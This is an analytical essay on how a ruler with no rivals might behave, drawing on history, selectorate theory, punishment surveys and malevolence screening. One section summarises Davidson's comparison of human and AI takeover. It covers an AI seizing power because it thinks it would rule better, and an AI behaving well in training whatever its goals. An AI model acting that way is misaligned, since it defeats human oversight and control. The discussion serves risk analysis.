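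Khrushchev and his allies arrested Beria in June 1953 and had him shot in December. After that, the losers of power struggles mostly lost their jobs instead of their lives, and when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. In Svolik's terms, an established dictatorship had become a contested one again. Both the ruler and the power of the people around him changed in 1953, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

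The killing also varied enormously under Stalin. Soviet police records list about 680,000 executions for political crimes in 1937 and 1938, and fewer than 3,000 in 1939. Stalin's character cannot have changed that much in a year. It may explain why he was willing to order the terror, but something else must explain why the terror began and ended when it did. Historians have suggested, among other explanations, that he wanted to get rid of possible traitors before a war he expected.

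Althaus and Baumann also argue from ordinary crime. Psychopathy strongly predicts murder, including planned murder, so it would be odd if such traits played no part in murder on a larger scale. The analogy is a little strained, because a murderer usually acts alone, while a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, most of them fairly ordinary.

### Power as a cause of cruelty

Perhaps ruling makes people cruel. Two psychological studies that Althaus and Baumann cite give this some support. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues put volunteers in charge of small groups and let them decide how much real money everyone received. Leaders could choose options that increased their own earnings while shrinking the group's total. Those with more followers or more options to choose from did so more often. Honest volunteers behaved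 better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

Cislak and colleagues (2018) found that people who felt they had power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while people who felt in control of their own lives were less so. A high position usually brings both kinds of power. A ruler with no rivals would have as much of each as anyone could, and the studies don't show which effect would be stronger. Leading a few followers in a laboratory game is also very different from ruling a country.

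Evidence from real rulers is mixed. If power steadily corrupted them, those who ruled longer should do more damage by the end, and growth should improve more after their deaths. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor the length of his rule predicted how growth changed after he died. But corruption could happen in the first year, or make rulers crueller without making them worse for the economy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Hitler had argued in *Mein Kampf* for violence against races he considered inferior almost a decade before he took office, and that Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Both men already had these aims before power gave them the means to act on them.

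If power corrupts, carefully choosing a singleton's founders may help less, depending on how the corruption works. Suppose, for illustration, that cruelty runs from 0 to 10, and that one candidate scores 2 and another 6. If power adds 3 points to everyone, they end at 5 and 9, and choosing the kinder one still makes a difference of 4 points. If power instead moves everyone three quarters of the way towards 9, they end at 7.25 and 8.25, and the choice makes a difference of only 1 point. Bendahan and colleagues' finding about honesty fits either pattern.

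A third possibility is that power doesn't change people and only frees them to do what they always wanted. Careful selection of rulers would then work in principle, but a candidate's past behaviour would be a poor guide, because he would not yet have had the power to do what he wanted. If power does corrupt people, but slowly, the historical record would understate how far it could corrupt a singleton's ruler, who could hold power for much longer than anyone has so far.

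### When cruelty pays

Political scientists often explain repression without mentioning personality. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and their colleagues developed the best-known of these explanations, selectorate theory. It distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in who rules, from the winning coalition, which is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. The winning coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few dozen generals in a military dictatorship.

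A hypothetical example shows how the size of a ruler's coalition can affect his choices regardless of his character. A ruler has $1 billion, which he can either hand out to his supporters or spend on roads and courts worth $300 to every citizen. If he needs 1,000 supporters, handouts give each of them $1 million, far more than they would gain from the roads and courts. If he needs 5 million, handouts give each of them only $200, so he does better to build the roads and courts.

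The same logic explains repression. Under a small coalition, most people get very little and have good reason to rebel, so the ruler spends part of the money on police. The police stay loyal because a new ruler would probably bring his own supporters and cut off their privileges. The larger the selectorate is relative to the coalition, the easier the police are to replace and the more loyal they have to be.

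Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold II of Belgium to illustrate how institutions affect rulers' behaviour. At home, Leopold was a constitutional monarch under whom governments limited child labour and extended the vote. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private property, his agents forced people to collect rubber and millions died. The contrast is strong evidence that institutions restrain rulers, but it doesn't show that any other king would have done the same in the Congo. Leopold had spent years trying to acquire a colony, unlike most kings of small countries.

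When Franco died in 1975, Spain got a new ruler under the same institutions. Juan Carlos inherited a position that Franco had designed to continue the dictatorship, but he helped to dismantle it. Althaus and Baumann cite him among rulers who did good in autocratic settings. Spain had become much richer and more open by then, so his character was not the only cause, but selectorate theory has some trouble explaining why a ruler would voluntarily enlarge the coalition he depends on.

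Torture is a harder test for explanations based on rulers' characters, since a sadist would be expected to enjoy it. James Vreeland (2008) examined annual torture scores for 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. Dictatorships with more than one legal party averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of torture, and those with one party or none averaged 2.8. If rulers' sadism drove torture, it should be more common where they face the least opposition. A better explanation is that regimes use torture to enforce limits on dissent. When the law allows some opposition, people go beyond what it permits and the police torture them for it. Most people are too frightened to oppose a regime that allows no opposition.

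The difference is real but accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the scores, so rulers' personalities and many other factors could explain much of the rest. The scores rely on reports from outside observers, who can see more in a country with opposition parties, so the most closed regimes may look better than they are. The data also leave out Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all ran one-party states that tortured people on an enormous scale.

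Fear of coups can explain a good deal of the violence that rulers direct at their own elites. Many dictators with no reputation for sadism have purged officers or set up rival militias to avoid being overthrown. Fear of a coup could explain why Stalin executed his leading generals in 1937. It can't explain most of the killings in the same terror, because most of the victims were peasants, former prisoners and members of ethnic minorities who had no chance of overthrowing him.

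For a singleton, the theory's prediction depends on how many supporters the ruler needs. A world government that answers to billions of voters would have reason to treat them decently even under an unpleasant leader, while a ruler who depends on a small guard would exploit everyone else. If machines replaced the guard, the ruler would need almost no supporters. He could then spend the money however he liked and still keep office. The theory predicts behavior from what a ruler must do to keep office, so it could not predict his spending, which would depend on his tastes. In the case that matters most here, an explanation would therefore have to include the ruler's character, which the theory leaves out.

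### Killing for a creed

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) makes the case for ideology as an explanation for atrocities mostly with numbers. It counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths, and the essay treats fanaticism (the combination of certainty, hatred of an enemy and unlimited violence) as a major driver of eight of them. In a second count, of episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of 253 million deaths, or 69%, and clearly non-fanatical actors for 16%. By type of regime, totalitarian states caused 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian states 30%, and democracies less than 3%.

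The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst events. The exceptions are the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between great powers, and Leopold's Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed. A "major driver" is one of the handful of most important causes, so other causes could be just as important in the same event. The co-authors say they are not historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain.

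Their most important decision was to count only intentional deaths. They left out the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and China's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million) because they judged those deaths unintentional. They did count the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For three nineteenth-century events with poor records, including the Taiping Rebellion, they also counted deaths from hunger and disease. They left out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades (more than 15 million deaths each) because most of those deaths came before 1800.

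Adding the famines and slave trades back in shows how much depends on these choices. The sums below use the essay's rough death tolls, including 27.5 million for British India and 15 million for each slave trade.

| What the count includes | Fanatical share |
|---|---|
| The essay's own count | 69% |
| Plus British Indian famines, as non-fanatical | 62% |
| Plus the Great Leap Forward too, as fanatical | 66% |
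| Plus the Great Leap Forward too, as non-fanatical | 56% |
| Plus both slave trades as well, with the Great Leap Forward as non-fanatical | 51% |

Fanatical cases account for a slim majority of deaths even in the least favourable version of the count, but a somewhat higher toll for the slave trades would remove that majority. In the essay's own count, about 48 million deaths would have to be reclassified to bring the fanatical share down to half. Reclassifying the Taiping Rebellion, with more than 20 million deaths, would not be enough alone. Some critics would also reclassify part of Japan's war in Asia, which they see as a fairly ordinary war of conquest.

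The essay counts only intended deaths, on the grounds that they best reveal what people want for its own sake and that better technology should make accidental deaths rarer. This is sensible for forecasting a singleton, but less so than it seems, because many killers want the death only as a means. Intended deaths are therefore evidence of ruthlessness at least as much as of hatred.

The starting date also excludes the Mongol conquests and most of the European conquest of the Americas from the count. Critics of the essay regard these as some of the worst atrocities in history and think they had more to do with an imbalance of power than with belief. The Mongols had found an extremely effective way of fighting, and the colonisers had far better weapons than the people they attacked. On this view, ideology often accompanies conflicts that would have happened anyway, and spreading power more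 evenly might have saved the victims, while a change of creed would not have.

After the Cold War, the United States had an enormous military advantage over everyone else, and there were few wars between states. An imbalance of power therefore seems dangerous mainly when the stronger side wants something terrible, or wants something badly enough not to care who gets hurt. But the United States was a democracy whose presidents had to face voters, courts and a free press, so its restraint is weak evidence about how an equally dominant dictatorship would behave.

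Even if the essay's figures are right, they don't show whether ideology or character explains the atrocities. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were fanatics, and Althaus himself thinks they also had strongly elevated dark traits, so the same deaths are evidence for both explanations. The figures also give the share of deaths that fanatics caused, not the share of fanatical regimes that killed on a large scale. A proper test would compare fanatical rulers with and without dark traits, and nobody seems to have made that comparison.

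If ideology is the main cause of atrocities, personality tests would miss some of the most dangerous founders of a singleton, because a sincere and gentle believer could easily pass them. A creed can also outlive the person who brought it to power. Stalin's death ended most of the killing, but the death of a fanatic who had trained all his possible successors might change very little.

### What a regime does to its people

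Cruelty could also spread from regimes to their citizens, or from citizens to their regimes. *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Craig Neumann, Scott Barry Kaufman and Leanne ten Brinke of 247,981 people in 75 countries. Participants answered twelve questions about the dark triad and twelve about a "light triad" of kinder attitudes, such as faith in humanity. People in full democracies reported the kindest attitudes, and people in autocracies scored higher on traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, education and income, and when they left out countries with very large samples, such as the United States and Brazil.

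The participants were all visitors to a personality-testing website, and in a poor dictatorship such people may be quite different from their neighbours. The study also compares only 75 countries, however many people answered in each. Someone who agrees that he tends to manipulate others may be describing what he has to do to get a flat or a hospital bed where he lives, and he might stop if he moved to Denmark.

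Neumann and his colleagues could not tell cause from effect because they measured everything at one time. Living under an autocracy may teach people to distrust and use one another. Callous citizens may also be more willing to accept an autocrat. If so, the ruler is partly a product of the society, and replacing him would change less than Althaus and Baumann hope. Neumann suspects that both happen and reinforce each other.

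The effect of a regime on people's characters matters for a singleton because its next rulers must come from its own population. If harsh government makes people harsher, each generation of candidates would be a little worse than the last, with no outside influence to reverse the trend. The same process could help a singleton with decent founders, since its institutions might produce kinder successors than any test could select.

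## What a ruler without rivals would want

The studies of monarchs and autocrats suggest that a ruler's qualities matter most where nobody can stop him. But all of those rulers had enemies, needed helpers and expected to die. To guess how a ruler would behave if none of this were true of him, we have to ask which reasons for cruelty would remain.

Rulers often torture and kill to frighten opponents, make people work or test the loyalty of their own officials. These reasons disappear once nobody can resist and machines do the work. The emperor Augustus came about as close to that position as an ancient ruler could. After Julius Caesar's murder, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anybody could kill for a reward. He defeated his last serious rival in 31 BC, then ruled for more than forty years and mostly did without such methods. The simplest explanation is that he no longer needed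 them, though age may have mellowed him.

Some cruelty is an end in itself, so security gives a sadist, an avenger or a retributivist no reason to stop. Victory could therefore make some rulers gentler and others far worse.

### When kindness and cruelty cost nothing

Optimists can argue that generosity would cost such a ruler little. If, for illustration, machines raised the world's output to a thousand times today's level and he kept 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still be ten times what the whole world produces now. Everyone else could be ten times richer, on average.

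A simple model shows how little sympathy this would take. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling feels about equally good. The ruler's satisfaction is then

ln(his own wealth) + *w* × (other people's welfare)

where *w* is the weight he puts on other people. Going from 99% of the world's wealth to all of it adds ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, while a doubling adds about 0.69. Even a very selfish man with a tiny positive *w* would give up the last 1%.

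The model also implies that a ruler with a slightly negative *w* would hurt people, since doing so would take almost none of his wealth. The size of *w* matters a great deal in a poor world, where he has to choose between spending on himself and on his subjects, but in a very rich world whether *w* is positive or negative matters more than its size. He may have a different *w* for each group, positive for the faithful and negative for heretics.

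It therefore matters that, as the optimists point out, most dark traits are not sadism. A callous or Machiavellian ruler probably has *w* close to zero, and vanity might push it slightly higher. But if *w* is exactly zero, his subjects are safe only while they are not in his way. He might want the land they live on, or prefer a world without them.

A secure ruler could also be better informed. The famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward grew worse partly because frightened officials reported harvests that did not exist. A superhuman AI adviser that did not fear the ruler could tell him the truth. But if he did not want to hear it, he could make the adviser flatter him instead.

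On the most hopeful view, the ruler would slowly become a better person. With no enemies, and centuries to talk things over with a wise adviser, he might tire of old hatreds. A commenter on *Alignment to evil*, an essay about what follows when the people who control a superhuman AI have bad aims, questioned the assumption that a dictator's moral concern would only expand. It might instead shrink as he grew more callous from treating people like dolls, or it might swing back and forth. People also tend to rethink their lives when something goes wrong, which would rarely happen to him.

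### Why safety might not soften him

A ruler can remain fearful after the real threats to him are gone. By 1952 nobody in the Soviet Union was in a position to remove Stalin, yet that year he had his own physician arrested. Better surveillance would not necessarily calm such a ruler. If an AI system watched 8 billion people for signs of disloyalty and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would still give him 8 million suspects. Nearly all of them would be harmless, but a paranoid ruler would see them all as enemies, and no rival could stop him from punishing them.

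A narcissist needs others to submit to him even when he is in no danger, and military power cannot rid him of the suspicion that his admirers are pretending. He might be satisfied with flattery, or he might keep testing whether it is sincere.

A sadist without rivals would lose his last restraints. A grudge usually ends when its target dies, but it would not have to if the ruler could extend his enemies' lives or copy their minds onto computers, as he might do for himself.

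The optimistic case describes most rulers with dark traits and the pessimistic case mostly describes a minority, so the two are largely compatible. Absolute security could improve the typical ruler while making the worst ones much worse, in which case we would learn little about the danger from the average effect.

### Davidson's comparison with an AI takeover

In January 2025 Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, asked how a human ruler of this kind would compare with an AI that seized the world for itself. He did so in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, which he described as rough notes. Forethought has a later, slightly more careful version with the same title.

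Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for seeming helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor a system's behaviour, and even its reasoning, much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

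Neither the average person nor the average AI would take over the world, so we have to compare the kind of person who would with the kind of AI that would. Davidson thinks this comparison counts against the AI, because we are less sure what it would value. Most people like friendship, games and pleasure, whereas an AI might care about something very strange.

AI systems can have better values than people on average, yet worse values among those that would seize power. In an example with invented numbers, where higher scores mean better values, people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Any person or AI system below −2 seizes power if they can.

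| | Average of all | Share below −2 | Average of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 16% | −3.6 |

The AI systems are better on the whole, but those that take over are worse.

Davidson argues that a cut-off like this is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect rules and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they would do with the future. An AI might want good things for everybody and take over because it expected to run the world better. A takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He also doubts that those values would be alien, because he thinks people and machines tend to divide the world into similar concepts. Even so, he concludes that thinking about takeover, and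 not just averages, should make us more worried about AI.

There is reason to worry about human rulers as well as AI ones. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects a person who takes over to be self-obsessed and have dark traits. He thinks such a person might behave better in power, because people with dark traits often behave badly to get something, and a world leader with fantastic technology has less to gain. But the person might also be sadistic or vengeful, traits he thinks an AI is less likely to have and which developers will try not to encourage. He also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats from other powerful agents, though one who followed an AI's advice might do as well as an AI.

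Davidson leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His main caveat is that developers increasingly train AI systems on tasks, such as writing software, where a computer checks the result and nobody rewards kindness. Systems trained that way might use the future for something with almost no value to people. He still expects them to care somewhat about human values, because some of their training would reward that.

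### What readers replied

Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, objected most strongly to the first step. One thought the argument was correct only if it is easy to give AI good values, and expected newer training methods, which reward results, to make that hard. When Davidson asked whether this changed how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it was, the reader said both. Another reader argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because that is how it would get through training. If that is right, we can learn very little from the kindness of existing systems about the ones that could take over.

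Another objection was that an AI takeover is more likely than a human one to kill everybody, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while many possible AI goals would lead to extinction as a side effect. Somebody answered that no human has ever been able to do without other people, so past conquerors spared those they needed, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. The objector replied that nearly everything people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, whether they want love or everyone cowering in fear. The other side thought that machines might make better company.

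An AI that killed everyone out of indifference would destroy the future but also end human suffering, whereas a ruler who wanted frightened subjects would keep them alive and afraid. One commenter wrote that, on some values, extinction could be preferable to rule by a person willing to inflict severe suffering. Others preferred the human ruler because the world might recover if he died or changed his mind. Davidson doubted that it would, since such a ruler would ask his AI how to make his power permanent.

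Not everyone thought the notes supported their title. A reader who had discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk came away thinking that human takeover would probably be better on average, though with significant uncertainty. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how a person behaves with total power, and their views of AI differed so much that the comparison could come out either way. The narrower claim, that sadism and revenge are mostly human dangers, was better supported. One reader listed human motives for making people suffer, such as religious dogma, envy, notions of justice and the wish to preserve a hierarchy, and pointed out that an AI would have no general reason to do so.

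### How many people endorse eternal punishment

Justice may be the most dangerous motive on that list, because decent people share it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. Its analysis covers only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves on two questions about what people deserve.

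To count as "consistent and concerning", a respondent had to meet all three of these conditions:

1. They gave at least 5 out of 7 for agreement with the statement that people should create hell if there is none, or if it ceases to exist, so that everyone evil suffers extremely and without end.
2. Asked how long the most evil or extremely immoral people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, they picked "Forever". The other options ran from "Not at all" to "Millions of years".
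3. Asked what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever, they answered 1% or more.

The survey also tried two other statements in place of the one about hell, with the same second and third conditions.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there is none | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
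| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7% or higher.

The best thing about the survey is its combined criterion, which is much stricter than any single question. In Pakistan 51% agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. But a drop that large suggests many people answered carelessly, and only 13% of the Pakistani respondents had passed the checks. Results from a stricter sample of 748 people across the six countries were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

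Online panels are not representative, and the essay warns that people paid per survey may read a question about hell as asking only whether they dislike evil people. Some may support hell as a deterrent, which is not retributivism. The average country had only about 180 respondents, so a figure of 12% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. I would not rely on the gap between any two countries, but even half the lowest figure in the table would be an alarming chance of a ruler holding such views.

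Agreement with the hell statement correlated at 0.25 with a sadism scale that has no questions about what people deserve, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. So sadists are somewhat more likely than other people to want a hell, but sadism accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

Hardly any of these respondents would torture anybody. In ordinary life, disgust, effort and the law keep people who say they would create a hell from creating one. The essay suggests that powerful AI could remove these obstacles by carrying out whatever someone said they wanted, so a survey answer could have nearly the effect of a ruler's order.

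### Illustration: a few sadists and many callous rulers

How much suffering we should expect from a ruler depends on the rare cases as well as the common ones. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1% of possible rulers are sadists who would each cause 1,000 units of suffering, that 9% are callous and would each cause 1 unit, and that the other 90% would cause none. The expected total is

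(0.01 × 1,000) + (0.09 × 1) = 10.09

The sadists account for 10 of the 10.09 units, or 99%. If a sadist causes only 10 units, they account for about half.

| Suffering caused by one sadist | Expected total | Sadists' share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 99% |

Excluding every callous ruler would reduce expected suffering by less than 1% if each sadist causes 1,000 units of suffering, but by almost half if each causes 10.

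The illustration leaves out people who believe in eternal punishment. If 5% of possible rulers do, which is below every figure in the survey's table, and each of them would also cause 1,000 units, the expected total rises to about 60 and the sadists' share falls to 17%. The main danger could then be a ruler with a normal personality and a terrible idea of justice.

### Suffering he never sees

Whether a sadist belongs near 10 units or near 1,000 depends largely on whether he wants suffering that he will never witness. If he has to watch, his own time limits how much suffering he wants. A man who watched one victim at a time for ten hours a day over fifty years would see 182,500 hours of pain, or about 21 years of continuous suffering. A ruler who condemned 1% of humanity to constant pain would cause 80 million years of it every year.

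Similarly, a commenter replying to Davidson thought that power-seeking people rarely care strongly about what happens in other galaxies. If so, the places a dictator saw himself might be bad and those within easy reach worse than average, while most of a settled universe would be fairly good. Another reader objected that most people have views about how strangers ought to live, and that those views can be ugly. A dictator who did not care about distant people would also have no reason to let them exist, since he could use their stars to keep himself alive longer.

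The objection applies better to believers than to sadists. Someone who enjoys cruelty wants an experience, and one person can have only so many. Someone who thinks the wicked must suffer wants a world in which none of them are comfortable, however far away they live. The essay on fanaticism similarly supposes that most people would be quite happy with a galaxy or two for themselves, whereas moral aims usually grow with the resources available.

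Some sadists may resemble believers in this respect, if knowing that their enemies are in pain or that their power extends further is enough for them. Research on sadism has not settled whether it is.

### What he would want on reflection

A ruler might also decide that he does not want to be cruel, and he could ask his AI to help him change. According to the essay on fanaticism, many people with strong dark traits seem aware of them and wish they didn't have them. The essay also says that most malevolent people's wishes are probably fairly self-centred and opportunistic, so somebody could persuade them to give up cruelty in exchange for something they liked better.

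A fanatic is more likely to approve of his own wishes. Some researchers have hoped to avoid bad outcomes by building AI that does what its user would want if he knew more, thought for longer and were more like the person he wished he were. But a fanatic may deny that learning more should change his beliefs, and the person he wishes he were may be more devout. The essay imagines a theocratic leader in 2040 who has spent his life torturing dissidents. To accept the truth, he would have to see his heroes as mistaken and his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his feelings might change the world to match his beliefs rather than correct them.

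Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an early version of this kind of AI, once suggested that terrorists clever enough to build one would also be humble enough to let it consider everyone's values. The essay argues that terrorists could steal the technology without being that humble. The alternative is to align the AI with fixed principles instead of a person, but this helps only if reasonable people choose the principles.

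If reflection leads some sadists but few fanatics to give up their harmful goals, sadists should cause a smaller share of long-run suffering than their initial wishes suggest. But nobody could force a ruler without rivals to reflect, and one who enjoys cruelty may never choose to.

### The inner circle

One ruler's wishes become world policy only if the people around him allow it. If he still depends on them, he has to bargain with them, which might moderate his extreme wishes, depending on what they can demand.

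Suppose ten people take over the world together, each with an independent 1% chance of being a sadist. If they divide the world into ten equal parts and leave one another alone, there is a 9.6% chance that a sadist rules at least one part. If the suffering a sadist causes is proportional to the territory he controls, the expected total is the same as under a single ruler with a 1% chance of being a sadist. If he would cause as much suffering with a tenth of the world as with all of it, the expected total is ten times higher. If instead every member can veto torture anywhere, it happens only when all ten want it, and the chance of that is almost zero.

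The same problem arises if no singleton forms. The essay on fanaticism reports that in January 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would arrive in a world with several competing powers. According to the essay, fanatics who permanently controlled only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering.

Trade could help, since the other members could offer a sadist something else in return for leaving people alone. Trade works best when aims are compatible. People who care only about pleasure and people who care only about wisdom could share a society whose members were both happy and wise, but no such arrangement would satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Fanatics may also see any compromise as betrayal.

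The members' characters are not independent either, because a seizure of power tends to bring together people who share a creed or tolerate the same crimes. Bargaining among them can then make things worse through what the essay calls "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by proposing ever harsher measures, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror. A member who proposed only executing the enemy, and nothing harsher, might look like a traitor. All of them might privately prefer mercy but not dare to say so.

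### Succession

Death has ended many cruel policies, but it can end kind ones too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decent ruler has a 1% chance of being followed by a cruel one, and that a cruel ruler has a 50% chance of being followed by a decent one. Over a very long time the share of cruel rulers settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

whoever founded the state. A cruel founder's line would last for two reigns on average, or 40 years if a reign lasts 20.

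If cruel rulers choose their successors so carefully that only 5% are decent, the share of cruel rulers rises to 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%, and a cruel line lasts 400 years on average. A decent founder's line would eventually fail too, but with a 1% risk at each succession, the chance of failure would take about 69 successions, or some 1,400 years, to reach 50%.

The founder's character therefore matters a great deal for the first few reigns and very little after that, as long as there are successions. This is reassuring if the founder is cruel, but discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by picking a good one.

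### Obedient AI and lock-in

Advanced AI could stop this process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a loyal automated army and police force, and a dictator who had them would not need to bargain with an inner circle. Radical life extension, or a copy of his mind on a computer, could remove the need for a successor. Even if he died, machines could keep following his instructions, and a successor might inherit his title but not control of the machines.

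*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. AI that does not share human goals might take over, while AI that faithfully pursues human goals would give whoever controls it more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. *Alignment to evil* argues that a superhuman AI could steer the world towards almost any narrow target. The people who control it would choose that target according to their own values, and anyone they did not care about would lose out.

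In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that permanently adopting today's best guesses risks locking in errors we can't yet see, and that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further and proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. A ruler who had seized power would have to agree to either plan, and would presumably do so only if he already had some doubts about himself.

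The rulers most willing to lock in their values permanently are also likely to be among those whose values are most dangerous to keep. A ruler who expects to learn something has reason to stay free to change course, since binding himself would mean giving up some of his power. A fanatic is already certain, and would see a future change of mind as corruption to guard against. A singleton could have several tolerable rulers who never lock in their values, and then permanently keep the values of the first ruler who does.

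## Screening people for malevolent traits

Nobody can undo the choice of a malevolent ruler once he has locked in his values, so it would help to identify malevolent people before they gain power. Althaus and Baumann propose "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, which would have to work even on a clever subject who lies or puts on an act. According to *What is malevolence?*, nobody has such a test yet.

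Most existing tests for malevolent traits are questionnaires or interviews, which Althaus and Baumann think a smart malevolent person can easily fool. Any job applicant can guess how an employer would want them to answer a question about hurting people. People who fake their answers when a lot is at stake are also plausibly more worrying than those who don't, so a questionnaire would tend to pass the most worrying people.

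A different weakness of clinical tests is that psychologists developed them largely on prisoners. The Psychopathy Checklist has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and American clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy from a total of 30. Eight items cover callousness, manipulation, grandiosity and lack of guilt. Most of the others cover things like impulsiveness, bad temper and youthful crime. A man with the highest score on those eight items and zero on the rest would get 16, far too low for a diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann think such a man is probably more dangerous than somebody who scores high on everything, because he can control himself. *Reimagining malevolence* likewise argues that current instruments identify the people whose harm is most obvious, who don't necessarily do the most harm.

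Personal impressions are not much better. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. Politicians may say such things to keep an ally happy. Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test could have made the malevolence of such men common knowledge that nobody could dismiss as slander. This seems too hopeful in Hitler's case, because many of his voters knew a good deal about him and supported him anyway. By 1933 Germans could read *Mein Kampf*, and a court had convicted him of treason for trying to seize power in 1923.

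### Asking people who know the candidate

Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues and friends about a person, though a malevolent person may have charmed some of them and could bribe others. One reader of *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a follow-up post from about 2024, had the impression that psychopathic people often get found out and have to keep changing their social circles. Another reader, Clare Harris, replied that asking acquaintances might work for people without much power, but that a powerful man's subordinates may fear he will work out who complained, and a narcissist's devoted followers may outnumber his critics.

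Colleagues and supervisors often fail to notice how bad a Machiavellian boss is, so former subordinates may be the best witnesses. They have seen how the candidate treats people he has power over, and they no longer depend on him. But there seem to be no figures for how often their reports correctly identify malevolent candidates for high office.

Investigators can also check a candidate's past conduct. Decent behaviour over twenty years is much harder to fake than good answers to an hour of questions, and a search may turn up fraud, violence or repeated lawsuits. But people can hide misconduct, and a cautious sadist may have a clean record only because he has never had power over anyone.

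### Behavioural tasks and involuntary reactions

Behavioural tests avoid asking people about themselves. One example is the coin-toss experiment by Moshagen and colleagues. Some people who reported two heads had really tossed them, so the experimenters could tell that a group had cheated but not who had. This makes the task good for research but nearly useless for judging one applicant. An applicant for an important job would also suspect a trick and report his tosses honestly.

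Some police forces avoid this problem by testing officers without telling them, for example by handing in a wallet full of cash and checking whether all of it reaches the lost-property office. Harris thinks such tests are worth considering for a few very important posts, despite the cost. But they test honesty about money, and a Machiavellian seeking a presidency has little reason to steal cash.

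Involuntary reactions might be harder to fake. Harris lists several, including electrical activity measured at the scalp, changes in pupil size, and how strongly a person blinks at a sudden noise while looking at unpleasant pictures. Researchers have tried some of these on prisoners and on children with behavioural problems, and found differences between groups.

William McAuliffe wrote his doctorate on how to stop people from managing the impression they make on such tests. He began as an optimist but gave up. In his reply to the post, he wrote that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier, so ordinary questionnaires usually predict more about an individual even though people lie on them. He thought that getting a stronger signal would require something very invasive, such as collecting, without permission, everything a person has ever written online. Harris answered that several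 noisy measures could work well together if their errors were unrelated, as when doctors combine two kinds of brain recording to diagnose epilepsy.

The polygraph shows how such tests can fail in practice. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* cites an accuracy of 77 to 95% for detecting lies, which is probably easier than assessing character because a lie concerns a particular fact. Yet Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

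### Brain scans

Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scanners might one day show whether somebody feels distress or pleasure at another's pain. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 review, gives some support for the part about distress. It covers seven studies that scanned people while they looked at emotional faces. In six of them, people with more psychopathic traits had weaker responses in some brain regions. However, most participants came from prisons or forensic hospitals, so the results may not apply to, for example, a military officer with no criminal record. Weak responses to other people's fear also suggest callousness rather than sadism, which would be the greater danger to people living under a singleton.

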